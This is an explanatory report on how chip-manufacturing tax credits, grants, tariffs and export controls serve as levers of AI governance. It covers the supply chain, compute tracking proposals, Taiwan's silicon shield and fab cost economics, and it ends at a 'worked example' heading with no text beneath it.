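# Tax credits, grants and tariffs for chip manufacturing as tools of AI governance

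## How advanced AI chips are made, and where

Governments influence where companies make semiconductors, the silicon chips inside computers, cars and missiles, mainly through tax credits, grants, cheap loans and tariffs. The United States has used all four since 2022, when Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act (the CHIPS Act), which created grants, loans and a tax credit for chip manufacturing. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, India and several European countries have their own programmes. Most of these measures began as ordinary industrial or defence policy. They matter for AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer the technology, because developers train and run advanced AI models on chips that only a handful of factories can produce.

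A grant is money that a government gives a company for a project and does not expect back. A tax credit cuts a company's tax by a set share of what it spends on, for instance, a new factory. With a subsidised loan, the government charges less interest, or accepts more risk, than a private lender would. A tariff is a tax on an imported good, which the importer pays at the border. An export control forbids the sale of chips, equipment or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or requires a licence for it.

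The US Section 48D credit refunds part of a company's investment in chip and chip-equipment factories, originally 25% and now 35% for property that goes into service after 2025. Direct pay lets a company take the credit in cash when it exceeds the tax the company owes. Guardrails limit what a subsidised company may build in China and other countries of concern. Section 232, part of a 1962 trade law, lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, including through tariffs. A tariff offset is relief from such a tariff for a company that invests in domestic production. Economists judge a subsidy largely by its additionality, the share of the subsidised investment that would not have happened without the subsidy.

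### One processor, from design to server

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the Rubin AI processor but has no chip factory. Its engineers lay out and simulate Rubin's circuits in specialised software, then send the finished plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence lead the market for this software. The industry calls firms like Nvidia "fabless". According to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), roughly 90% of semiconductor firms are fabless, but they earn only a third of the industry's revenue.

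Nvidia is the largest supplier of compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five designers and converts each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a popular older model, by comparing rated peak speeds. Nvidia's share is smaller in a simple count of chips, where a modest chip counts as much as a powerful one. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, in 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026), expects Nvidia to supply 33.1% of the 26 million AI processors it forecasts for 2027. The rivalry affects where chips are made less than it might seem, because TSMC, the Taiwanese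 foundry, makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its competitors.

A fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, depends on machines that few companies can build. In lithography, the central step, a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a coated wafer. Other machines etch the pattern in and add new material, and the cycle repeats for each layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines that produce it, so a new leading-edge fab in Ohio or Saxony would still need Dutch machines. American and Japanese firms, among them Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, dominate the market for much of the other equipment. *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023) also places production of the most sophisticated tools mainly in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

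TSMC makes Rubin on its 3-nanometre process. Technicians test each finished wafer for defects, then cut it into separate chips, or dies. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported TrendForce's estimate of 72.5% for the second quarter, which is within a point of Counterpoint's figure for that quarter. The market-research firm IDC (2026) expects TSMC's share to be 44% for the year, but it uses a broader definition of the market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs.

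Production is more concentrated for the most advanced chips, which those shares do not separate out. In 2023 Diamond and colleagues put Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chips (chips that process data rather than store it) at more than 90%. That figure is now somewhat dated. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. However, both products were the companies' own processors, one for laptops and one for phones, and Counterpoint Research still sees Samsung's yield, the proportion of usable chips from each wafer, as the obstacle to winning outside orders.

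Rubin also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. South Korea's SK hynix had half of the market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year before, while Samsung's share more than doubled, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Early in 2026, industry sources quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) said SK hynix had about two-thirds of Nvidia's orders that year for HBM4, the generation of memory Rubin uses. A Counterpoint research director, in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026), expects Samsung, which is also South Korean, to have the largest share in 2027.

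Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working AI chip. TSMC dominates this step as well. Its CoWoS process mounts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon with wiring fine enough to connect them. IDC reports monthly capacity targets of 125,000 wafers for CoWoS and 165,000 for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which also makes chips for phones and PCs. Governments that want domestic AI chips can easily overlook packaging, but a country with a leading-edge fab and no advanced packaging has to send its processors abroad for finishing.

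The processors are then built into servers and racks. Nvidia relies mainly on three Taiwanese manufacturers, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, for this step. The other designers use overlapping sets of suppliers. According to DIGITIMES, Celestica of Canada is Google's core partner for complete racks, and Foxconn will take less than 10% of that work in 2027. DIGITIMES also reports that Wistron makes the processor modules for AMD's new Helios rack, and that Wistron's affiliate Wiwynn shares final assembly with the American firm Sanmina. Assembly is the least exclusive part of the supply chain. These firms can build a server plant far faster than anyone can build a fab, and they already run plants in several countries, including Mexico.

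| What the share counts | Largest companies and their home countries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power shipped, April–June 2026 | Nvidia (US) 62.5%, Google (US) 25.4% | Epoch AI, in Hindustan Times |
| Foundry revenue, July–September 2026 | TSMC (Taiwan) 75%, Samsung (South Korea) 6%, SMIC (China) 5%, UMC (Taiwan) 4%, GlobalFoundries (US) 3% | Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory, April–June 2026 | SK hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (US) 18% | Counterpoint Research |
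| All working memory (DRAM), April–June 2026 | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 25%, Micron 24%, CXMT (China) 10% | Counterpoint Research |

### Leading-edge and mature chips

Leading-edge chips are made with the most advanced processes in volume production, which in 2026 are roughly the 3- and 2-nanometre generations. The nanometre labels no longer match any real dimension on the chip, but the principle behind them still holds. Shrinking every line by 30% cuts each transistor's area by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit. Mature chips come from older processes. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the chip that powers a car window, which may differ little from one made ten years ago but must survive years of extreme temperatures without replacement.

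The cutoff for "leading-edge" chips changes over time, and writers set it differently. Diamond and colleagues count anything below 16 nanometres, a far wider class than the processes needed for Rubin. The definition used affects what a claim about subsidies means. Cars, machinery and weapons run largely on mature chips, and a shortage of them can stop an assembly line, but a new fab for mature chips adds almost nothing to the supply of AI processors.

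### Why so few companies build leading-edge fabs

Bown and Wang put the cost of a new fab at around $20 billion. Goldberg and colleagues give about $2 billion, which fits an older or smaller plant better than one for leading-edge chips. At $20 billion, the cost per wafer depends heavily on how busy the machines are. Suppose, for illustration, that a company writes off a $20 billion fab over five years and that the fab can process 25,000 wafers a month. The building and equipment then cost about $13,300 per wafer at full use and $22,200 at 60% use, not counting staff, chemicals or power. The marginal cost, the cost of making one more wafer once the factory exists, is low by comparison, so a newcomer has to expect companies with idle machines to cut prices to fill them.

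Foundries deal with the problem by pooling orders from many designers. TSMC has so many customers that its fabs are close to full. 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026) quotes an analyst who in August put utilisation at 96% and expected it to reach 100% by the end of the year. The same analyst put TSMC's capital spending for 2026 at $62 billion, enough for about three new fabs at the price Bown and Wang give. Few companies could raise that much even in a boom, and chipmaking has a long history of busts.

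Fabs also take years to build, so a company has to guess at demand well before it sells anything. The memory market shows how slowly supply responds. Counterpoint's analysts told IT之家 that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, mostly because prices rose. Shipments grew only about 4% from the previous quarter. Although buyers are competing for supply, the analysts don't expect the main new memory fabs to start production until 2028.

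Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, which is the hardest thing for a newcomer to buy. Bown and Wang cite a study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow of memory chips between 1974 and 1992, which found that unit costs fell 20% every time cumulative output doubled, largely because yields improved. If the first unit costs *C*, the unit cost after *n* doublings is *C* × 0.8ⁿ. A company that has made eight times as many chips as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit costs are about half its rival's (0.8³ = 0.51). Goldberg and colleagues, using data from 2004 to 2019, estimate a similar rate of around 22%.

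A good part of this learning crosses borders through shared customers, equipment suppliers, joint research and engineers who change jobs. When the economists leave these spillovers out of their model, the estimated learning effect shrinks considerably. The spillovers matter for subsidies because they let a country that starts late catch up faster than a simple learning curve implies, provided foreign firms are willing to teach it. Goldberg and colleagues found no domestic chip industry outside the United States that had grown without substantial foreign technology. They see this as one reason China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of its neighbours, which had better access to that technology as American allies.

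### How much the United States makes

Politicians usually say that the US share of world chip manufacturing has fallen from nearly 40% in 1990 to around 10% now. The figures originate with the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade group, and measure the share of the world's wafer-processing capacity located in the US, regardless of who owns the fabs or what kind of chips they make. Diamond and colleagues report a similar decline, from 37% to 12%, but date the higher figure to 1999. The US share can fall even if US output does not, because capacity elsewhere, above all in East Asia, grew much faster. This was partly due to the cost gap, the extra cost of building and running a fab in one country compared with the cheapest realistic alternative.

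In December 2025 the Secretary of Commerce reported to the president that the United States "fully manufactures" only about 10% of the chips it requires, according to a presidential proclamation of January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). This 10% is a share of American needs and is easy to confuse with the 10% share of world capacity. The proclamation does not define "fully", but the natural reading is that every step takes place in the United States, so a chip made in a Texas fab and packaged in Malaysia would not count. The Secretary also found that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips. If both findings use the same unit, the country makes about 2.5% of the world's chips (a tenth of a quarter) from start to finish for its own use.

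Both percentages count AI processors together with chips for car windows, so neither measures how much AI hardware the country could make by itself. They also don't show where companies are based. Micron is American, and its memory goes into Rubin, but when it described its expansion plans in June 2026, it pointed to a new factory in Taiwan and a new packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Singapore (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*).

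## Why governments treat chip factories as a lever over AI

A government that wants to influence AI has few physical things to act on. Trained models and datasets are files that can be copied, and algorithms spread through papers and job changes. Chips, however, are physical objects made in a small number of factories. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument for using them as a point of control, based on four properties of compute.

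Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a lot of hardware in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, so it is hard to hide from its power supplier. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A published algorithm cannot be withdrawn, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. And it comes from a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, above all TSMC and ASML.

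On this view, compute is worth governing because AI capability has grown along with it. The compute used to train notable models grew about 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. The AI boom has surely raised both shares, but a regulator could still target AI chips without regulating those in phones, cars and laptops.

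Most of the paper's proposals apply to data centres and chip sales. Fabs matter to its argument because they are one of the narrowest points in the supply chain, whichever country they are in. The case for subsidising domestic fabs therefore needs a further premise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) provides one by arguing that countries that rely on Taiwan for AI chips can lose access to them, so governments should use subsidies to cover the extra cost of building at home, which would also improve their bargaining power.

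Later work has mainly debated how long the lever will last. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the compute supply chain have only one, and expects this concentration to continue for the foreseeable future. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, both think the time left to use the lever is shrinking. Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it.

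A government that pays for domestic chip factories may want a supply of chips during a war over Taiwan, legal authority over chipmakers, the power to deny chips to rivals, or a way to track where chips go. Officials tend to describe all of these goals as national security, but a factory that serves one may do little for another.

### Chips during a war or blockade over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a blockade could stop the island's chip exports without damaging any fabs. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that losing Taiwanese chips would cut US economic output by 11%, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) cites estimates that a major disruption could raise US logic chip prices by more than half. Both figures are projections of an event that has never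 happened, and the association's members receive the subsidies that its forecast helps to justify.

The damage to AI would mainly be lost growth. Data centres would keep running on the chips they already have, but developers could no longer multiply their compute every year, as they are used to doing. The countries with the most chips installed would keep their lead for as long as the hardware lasted.

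Schmidt, who ran the office that awarded the CHIPS Act grants, writes in *Tariffs alone will not achieve the goal of revitalising domestic semiconductor manufacturing* that the US share of leading-edge manufacturing had fallen to zero before the Act. Jacobs reports that projects under way should raise US chip capacity by about half by 2030, but that the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips. Because the US uses about a quarter of the world's chips, that output would cover at most about two-fifths of its demand (10 ÷ 25), assuming every American-made chip was sold at home and matched what buyers needed.

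In an emergency, though, the first few domestic fabs are worth far more than the last. Sastry and colleagues note that the Defense Production Act lets the US government have its own orders filled first, so officials could reserve a small output for weapons and the most important AI work. Diamond and colleagues similarly call a realistic amount of domestic production an "insurance policy", and expect the United States to remain heavily dependent on its partners even if the policy succeeds. Economists have tried to estimate how large a subsidy the risk of disruption would justify.

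American fabs can protect the supply of AI chips only if the rest of the supply chain survives too. An AI processor made in Arizona still needs memory, mostly from South Korea, and advanced packaging, for which TSMC has promised to build facilities in Arizona. It also needs engineers. TSMC's finance chief told CNBC that the company sends hundreds of them back and forth between its Taiwanese sites when it introduces a new process, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*. An American fab cut off from Taiwan could probably keep making its existing chips, but it would struggle to move to the next generation.

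The right kind of fab also depends on whose supply the government wants to protect. Bradford, Li and Waxman note in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the latest US stealth fighter still has systems with 90-nanometre chips, a technology about twenty years old. For chips like these, a stockpile may be cheaper than a factory, and Diamond and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon buy several years' worth in advance. Stockpiling works poorly for AI processors because each new generation makes the last one less valuable. A government that wants to keep AI development going through a long blockade of Taiwan has no good substitute for leading-edge fabs elsewhere.

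### Legal authority over the companies that make chips

The United States already claims authority over most advanced fabs abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can control an item made in a foreign factory if American technology, software or equipment helped produce it, even if the item contains nothing American and never enters the United States. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a December 2024 extension of the rule covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains even one American chip, and the department tells exporters to presume that all foreign chipmaking equipment contains one.

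Foreign chipmakers' plants in China also depend on American tools. In 2025 Washington decided to end an exemption that had let TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix ship American equipment freely to their Chinese plants, according to *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025). It said it would grant licences to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. SK hynix makes about 35% of its DRAM in China. Sanjeev Rana, head of Korea research at the brokerage CLSA, thought that Washington ultimately wanted the companies to build memory fabs in the United States. If so, the export control served partly the same purpose as a subsidy.

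The latest rule goes further by requiring foundries and packaging firms anywhere in the world to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips if Washington has not approved or authorised the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that these firms must presume any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or better and above a certain transistor count is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer attests otherwise.

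The Commerce Department released this rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. That same day, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some deliveries, including phone chips, to Chinese customers, according to Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, says TSMC also held shipments to designers outside China. TSMC has not confirmed the pause. If the reports are right, within days a US agency changed what factories in Taiwan and South Korea shipped, without needing a fab in Arizona.

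A domestic fab also gives the US government authority over production. Export rules govern where chips, tools and know-how may go, but they don't allow American officials to enter a fab in Taiwan, put one customer's order ahead of another's or cap the plant's output. Congress can authorise all of this at a plant on American soil, whoever owns it. This authority would also outlast America's lead in equipment and design software, which the foreign direct product rule depends on. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) ranks export controls as the most far-reaching US lever over AI development abroad, but warns that other countries may switch to substitutes over time.

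For many AI rules, however, who designs a chip matters more than where it is made. Nvidia, Google and AMD are American, so a US law that required every AI processor to report its location would bind them wherever TSMC made the chips. A TSMC plant in Arizona is also subject to two governments. Taiwan amended its law in 2025 so that it can block overseas investments that threaten its security, according to MEXC's *Lutnick says Taiwan must help America produce up to half*.

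### Denying chips to rivals

The November rule clearly shows that a government can deny chips to a rival without making them itself. It needs to control something the manufacturer can't replace, as the United States does with equipment and design software. Bradford and colleagues argue that the American political system in any case favours export controls, which the executive can impose largely alone, over large-scale industrial policy.

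Domestic fabs help indirectly, by making it less risky for a country to deny chips to others. A government that gets nearly all its AI chips from Taiwan, 80 miles from China, has to consider how China might retaliate. But fabs at home would protect it against only some kinds of retaliation, because a fab in Arizona depends on imported materials and machines, just as one in Taiwan does. In October 2025 China issued export rules covering rare-earth products made abroad, and King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025) describes them as highly similar to the American foreign direct product rule.

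Subsidies can also secure commitments that export law does not impose, since companies that take the money accept limits on their expansion in China. But any such restriction gives the rival a reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the main risks of compute governance, and China already makes some of its own AI chips.

### Tracking and verifying chips

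A government that wants to know who has large amounts of compute would do best to start at the fab. Barnett argues that it is much easier to track new chips as they leave a few factories than to find chips that companies have already sold, resold or smuggled. Several proposals build on this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a registry in which chipmakers record how many AI chips they produce, what the chips can do and who buys them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody, in which firms document every transfer, and continuous monitoring of fabs by inspectors and cameras.

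Some proposals go beyond counting chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers inspections to check that a fab makes only authorised designs or stays below a maximum number of chips. It also considers shutting fabs down, which other countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor and let its governing council limit how many AI chips are made worldwide each year.

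None of this exists yet, and some of the hardware is years away. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips and finds that those most needed for an international treaty are the least mature. One of these is an on-chip meter that records how much computation the chip has done. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 1.5 to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined adversary.

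Domestic fabs add little to the inspection of AI chips, because the number of companies and governments that must agree to inspection matters much more than where the factories are. Congress could already order inspections of American plants, which might be a useful trial, but a registry that covered only those plants would miss most of the world's AI chips. A registry that covered TSMC's plants in both Arizona and Taiwan would include most of them. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would have to let the other verify its plants and those of its allies.

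### Whether subsidies spread production too widely

If control depends on chipmaking being concentrated in a few countries, governments that pay for new fabs may be destroying the concentration they hope to use. The United States, the European Union, Japan, India and others are all subsidising production, and a tracking or restraint agreement would need the consent of each new host government. Barnett advises keeping the supply chain narrow and, at a minimum, allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to comply with a future verification regime.

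Subsidies among allies have so far moved factories without doing much to reduce the industry's concentration in a few companies. TSMC's construction in Arizona adds a site, but no new leading-edge company or supplier of lithography machines. In January 2026, more than three years after the CHIPS Act passed, TSMC still made most of the world's advanced chips, according to MEXC. All five leading-edge manufacturers that Schmidt counts, including the memory makers, are now building in the United States, which puts more of the supply chain within reach of one legislature.

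The objection applies more strongly to subsidies meant to create new leading-edge producers, and most strongly to a separate Chinese supply chain. Export controls have probably done more to encourage that supply chain than American grants have, although China was working towards independence before the controls began. Barnett would accept that risk because controls on equipment also keep other countries from building leading-edge fabs.

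### More fabs and more AI

Sastry and colleagues think that government support for chip manufacturing has probably already sped up AI by helping companies cut costs, invest in research and expand production. Their evidence is thin. They cite work by Chen, Lin and Chu from 2013, nearly a decade before the CHIPS Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar claim in November 2026 when it called the Section 48D credit a "backdoor AI subsidy". It noted that TSMC's Arizona fab makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors and that SK hynix's planned plant in Indiana will make high-bandwidth memory. Cato objects that Congress is subsidising the data-centre boom while also trying to restrain it. People who want slower AI development for safety reasons object to the subsidies on different grounds.

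Cato also argues that most of the investment would have happened without the credit, and the two claims are in tension. A subsidy for factories that companies would have built anyway wastes public money, but it doesn't produce more AI chips. Even a subsidy that changes a company's plans may only move a factory from one country to another. Suppose that half of the subsidised capacity would not have been built in the United States without the money, and that two-thirds of that half would have been built in Taiwan or South Korea instead. Only a sixth of the subsidised capacity then adds to world capacity (½ × ⅓). The share could be even lower if lithography machines or memory are the bottleneck, because a new fab would then take supplies from an existing one.

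The effect is harder to dismiss over a longer period. If governments keep paying for capacity, the world will probably end up with more than the market alone would have built, and with cheaper compute. Supporters of faster AI would welcome that. Others may one day want to slow AI down, and Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly quota on AI chip production as one way to do so. A quota would raise prices and probably cut chipmakers' profits, so powerful companies would oppose it. Imposing one would be especially awkward for a country that had just paid those companies to expand.

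Another proposal is a "compute reserve", in which governments buy most of the leading AI chips at market prices and release them at a pace they judge safe. Chipmakers would still have an incentive to build, so a country could have domestic fabs and still slow AI. But the reserve would be very expensive, the chips would lose value in storage, and whoever ran it would hold a great deal of power.

### Slow factories and fast software

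TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began production there in 2024. Cato notes that under Treasury rules, a project that starts construction in 2026 can enter service up to ten years later and still claim the credit. AI changes much faster. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over the four years it took to get Arizona running, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 81 at the low end (3⁴) and about 13 million at the high end (60⁴). The width of this range mainly shows that nobody knows the rate, but even at the low end, a model that needs a giant cluster when construction starts may need only a modest one when the fab opens.

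Sastry and colleagues argue that although efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, developers at the frontier spend the savings on larger models, so the most capable systems still tend to come from whoever has the most chips. Control of the newest chips therefore still matters if the danger lies in being first to something new, but it gives less protection every year against a fixed capability, such as helping someone to design a pathogen. It is less effective still once a dangerous model exists, because, as Barnett notes, a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a single cluster of a few to run.

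A new fab is therefore a poor response to any AI risk expected within the next few years, whereas an export rule can take effect in three days. Subsidies affect who will make chips in the 2030s. Meters and other on-chip controls could be in wide use at about that time if chip companies started developing them now.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

Commentators call Taiwan's dominance in chips its "silicon shield" because it gives the United States and its allies a strong reason to deter a Chinese attack. When TSMC announced a $100 billion expansion in Arizona in March 2025, people in Taiwan feared losing that protection (Li, 2025, *TSMC chip plans in US fuel China security fears in Taiwan*). By July 2026, the company's commitments in the United States had grown to $265 billion (Voice of America, 2026, *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race*).

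Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, responds to this worry by asking how the United States could protect Taiwan if Taiwan made 95% of the chips. His reasoning seems to be that a country can't fight a war if it loses its chip supply on the first day. Others reply that investment in the United States strengthens Taiwan's silicon shield. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that Taiwan's leverage comes from its companies' capabilities rather than the location of their factories, and that shared production lines give Washington more reason to avoid a disruption. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* likewise suggests that joint investment in AI chips could strengthen the shield.

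These replies hold only while Taiwan has chipmaking capabilities that Arizona lacks, and its government is trying to preserve that lead. In March 2025 a presidential spokesperson cited a policy of keeping TSMC's overseas fabs at least one generation behind those at home. By January 2026 CNBC was describing a two-generation rule. Lutnick wants the United States to have 40% of leading-edge manufacturing before the administration leaves office, and has threatened Taiwan with 100% tariffs if too little production moves. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called a demand to move 40% of the island's capacity "impossible", according to Asia Financial's *Taiwan Says it Won't Move 40% Chipmaking or Advanced Tech to US*. A SemiAnalysis analyst told CNBC that the shield should stay strong until the end of the decade.

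It is uncertain whether Taiwan's silicon shield deters anyone. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* notes that the use of chips as a weapon in the rivalry between the United States and China has undermined the older belief that mutual dependence keeps the peace. If the shield does work, it is because losing Taiwan would be a disaster for its customers, which is the problem American fabs are supposed to solve. If those fabs end up covering two-fifths of US demand, mostly with older processes than Taiwan's, the United States would still be largely exposed to the loss of Taiwan's chips, so Taiwan would keep most of its shield.

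## How each tool changes a company's decision to build

A company choosing a site for its next fab compares what the plant would cost and earn in each place, and an American site usually starts at a disadvantage. *Chipping Away at Competitiveness*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, puts the cost gap between the United States and its Asian competitors at about 30% over ten years of building and running a fab. Other estimates range from under 10% to more than 100%, mainly because they compare different things.

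### Estimates of the cost gap

The 30% figure probably comes from *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020), a report from the consultancy BCG and the chipmakers' trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association. Its cost estimates cover investment and ten years of running costs, minus government incentives. On that basis, a US fab cost about 30% more than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37% to 50% more than one in China.

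Varas and colleagues attribute 40% to 70% of this gap to more generous government incentives abroad, 15% to 40% to labour and utilities, and 15% to 20% to capital spending. Without that difference in incentives, a 30% gap would shrink to between 9% and 18%. The study came out two years before the CHIPS Act, when US incentives covered 10% to 15% of a fab's ten-year cost, compared with 25% to 30% in Taiwan and Singapore. ITIF's 30% figure therefore excludes the new federal subsidies and overstates the remaining gap.

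TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) finds that TSMC pays less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. Labour costs differ enormously between the two places, but modern fabs are so automated that labour makes up less than 2% of the total cost. Equipment accounts for well over two-thirds, and its price is much the same everywhere.

A reader then pointed out that the firm's own cost model showed Arizona wafers at more than double the Taiwanese cost. *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact* (Hutcheson, 2025) explains that the 10% figure compares two hypothetical fabs of the same size, built at the same time with the same machines. The higher figure compares Arizona with TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, which has already written off much of its early cost. The 10% figure is the better guide for a company choosing where to put a new fab, because the old fab exists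 either way. The comparison with Fab 18 matters more for judging whether the new plant could survive a price war.

A separate estimate supports the lower figure. In *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, Zhuo and Tiew use data from 2004 to 2015 to estimate that TSMC's marginal cost was 9.43% lower in Taiwan than in North America.

Analysts disagree about labour partly because they study different fabs. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* models a plant for 28-nanometre chips, an older process that needs cheaper machines. Labour is still less than 10% of costs there, but it explains about half of the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States. Higher American wages account for three-quarters of the labour difference, and higher hourly productivity in Taiwan accounts for most of the rest. Construction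 explains another 30% to 40% of the gap. Cheap American power narrows the gap, which would otherwise be 15% bigger.

Construction estimates vary even more. McKinsey estimates that a fab's building, without the equipment, costs at least twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. RecentlyHeard's *TSMC Is Accelerating Arizona Fab Buildout To Capitalize On AI Demand* (2026) cites a CNBC interview with TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, that puts the cost at four to five times as much. The higher ratio may reflect the cost of starting on a new site. If it also applied to every later building, it would be hard to reconcile with a wafer cost only 10% higher.

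TSMC's accounts allow a rough check. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC forecast that its new overseas fabs would cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. In October it put the reduction for 2026 at close to 2 points, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). If these fabs bring in a tenth of TSMC's revenue and charge Taiwanese prices, their margins would be about 20 points lower than in Taiwan and their costs per wafer roughly 60% higher. That is far above 10%, but these fabs are new and still small, so their heavy depreciation is spread over little output.

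Some of the disadvantage may fade as the sites grow, though TSMC's history gives reason for doubt. In 1996 it set up WaferTech, a joint-venture fab in Washington state. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that WaferTech took four years to run normally, and that its profit margin on identical products stayed 20% to 25% below that of the Taiwanese fabs.

### The present value of a fab

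Companies usually weigh such an investment by its net present value (NPV), which is what the project is worth after it has paid back its cost. Money that arrives later counts for less, because the company could have invested it elsewhere in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar due in one year is worth about 93 cents today (1 ÷ 1.08). For a fab that runs for *T* years:

NPV = (R₁ − C₁)/(1 + r) + (R₂ − C₂)/(1 + r)² + … + (R_T − C_T)/(1 + r)^T − I

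Here R is each year's revenue, C is that year's running cost, r is the discount rate and I is the investment. If revenue and running costs stay the same every year, the formula simplifies to NPV = A × (R − C) − I, where A is the sum of the yearly discount factors. For ten years at 8%, A is 6.71.

Grants and tax credits reduce the upfront investment (I), and a subsidised loan reduces the cost of financing it. A tariff raises revenue (R), because foreign rivals have to charge more in the country that imposes it and the domestic fab can raise its prices to match. None of these tools lowers operating costs (C), where a high-wage country's disadvantage lasts longest. A subsidy for each wafer produced would offset that disadvantage, and McKinsey considers transparent payments of that kind the most effective.

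### A worked example

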